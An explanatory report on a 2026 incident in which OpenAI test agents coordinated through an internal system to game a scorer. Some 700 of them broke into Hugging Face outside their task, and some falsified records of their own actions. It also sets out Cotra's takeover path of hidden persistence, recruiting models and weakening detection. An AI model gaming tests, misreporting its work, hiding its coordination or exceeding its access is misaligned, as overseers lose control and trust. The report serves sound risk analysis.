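In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later wrote of dangerous actions "that no human directed". The most detailed public account of what the agents were trying to do is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

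To test how well agents could exploit flaws in software, OpenAI started tens of thousands of them, each meant to work alone. Many had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were told to use could not produce the required answer. Some of these agents looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave one another messages in an internal system for distributing software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

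Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, and they could have submitted those answers for a perfect score. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, so they set up large joint projects to deceive it. OpenAI had never set up such a check. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Their recorded reasoning showed that they knew this was outside their task.

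The agents organised much of this themselves. Some assigned work to hundreds of others, and some ruined their own chances at the test to get information for the group. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified records of what an agent had done. These falsifications were small trials aimed at the automated scorer, not at people.

The incident can be described less dramatically. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* emphasises that OpenAI had told the model to pursue advanced attacks and that a weakness in the test environment gave it access to the internet. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* finds that the methods were largely familiar from attacks by people. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently related to tests like the one they were taking. These points help explain why the agents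 chose hacking and why it worked, but OpenAI had not asked for this attack, since the instructions restricted each agent to one flaw in one program.

It was not the only such case. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. We can't calculate a rate of misbehaviour from this count without knowing how many agents ran and how closely people were watching them.

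The break-in counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the harm came before deployment. OpenAI also had a warning, because agents had already misused the same internal system. The company replaced that system with a clean copy on 6 July, but two days later agents were using the new one to communicate. However, the failure involved ordinary security, and stricter isolation might well have prevented it. The incident shows that a leading company did not control its agents, but it does not show that controlling them requires a scientific breakthrough.

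As evidence of existential risk, the incident falls far short of RAND's four requirements. The agents were trying to get a good test score, not to harm humanity. They gained access to computers but not to weapons or factories. Their deceptions were modest, and the agents depended entirely on OpenAI's machines. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at once, probably because an outside process ended them, and the attack faded. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

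According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, accessing real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The agents in July showed early forms of several of these abilities. METR's investigation did not cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI models, including one that had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts.

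Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a far more alarming conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the path she fears, agents first establish a hidden and lasting presence inside an AI company. They then recruit newer models, weaken the systems meant to detect them and gradually gain control of the company's research. After that, governments and armies that depend on the same AI would be vulnerable.

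In August 2026, Cotra expected that the most advanced agents would probably be able to take the first step, establishing such a hidden presence, within six months. Her timetable is itself an extrapolation, based largely on the jump between two points half a year apart, but unlike a forecast from twentieth-century growth, it predicts something people can look for. Commenters on the essay doubted that most ways of seizing power would be available to AI within six months, and one asked why OpenAI had not disconnected the test computers.
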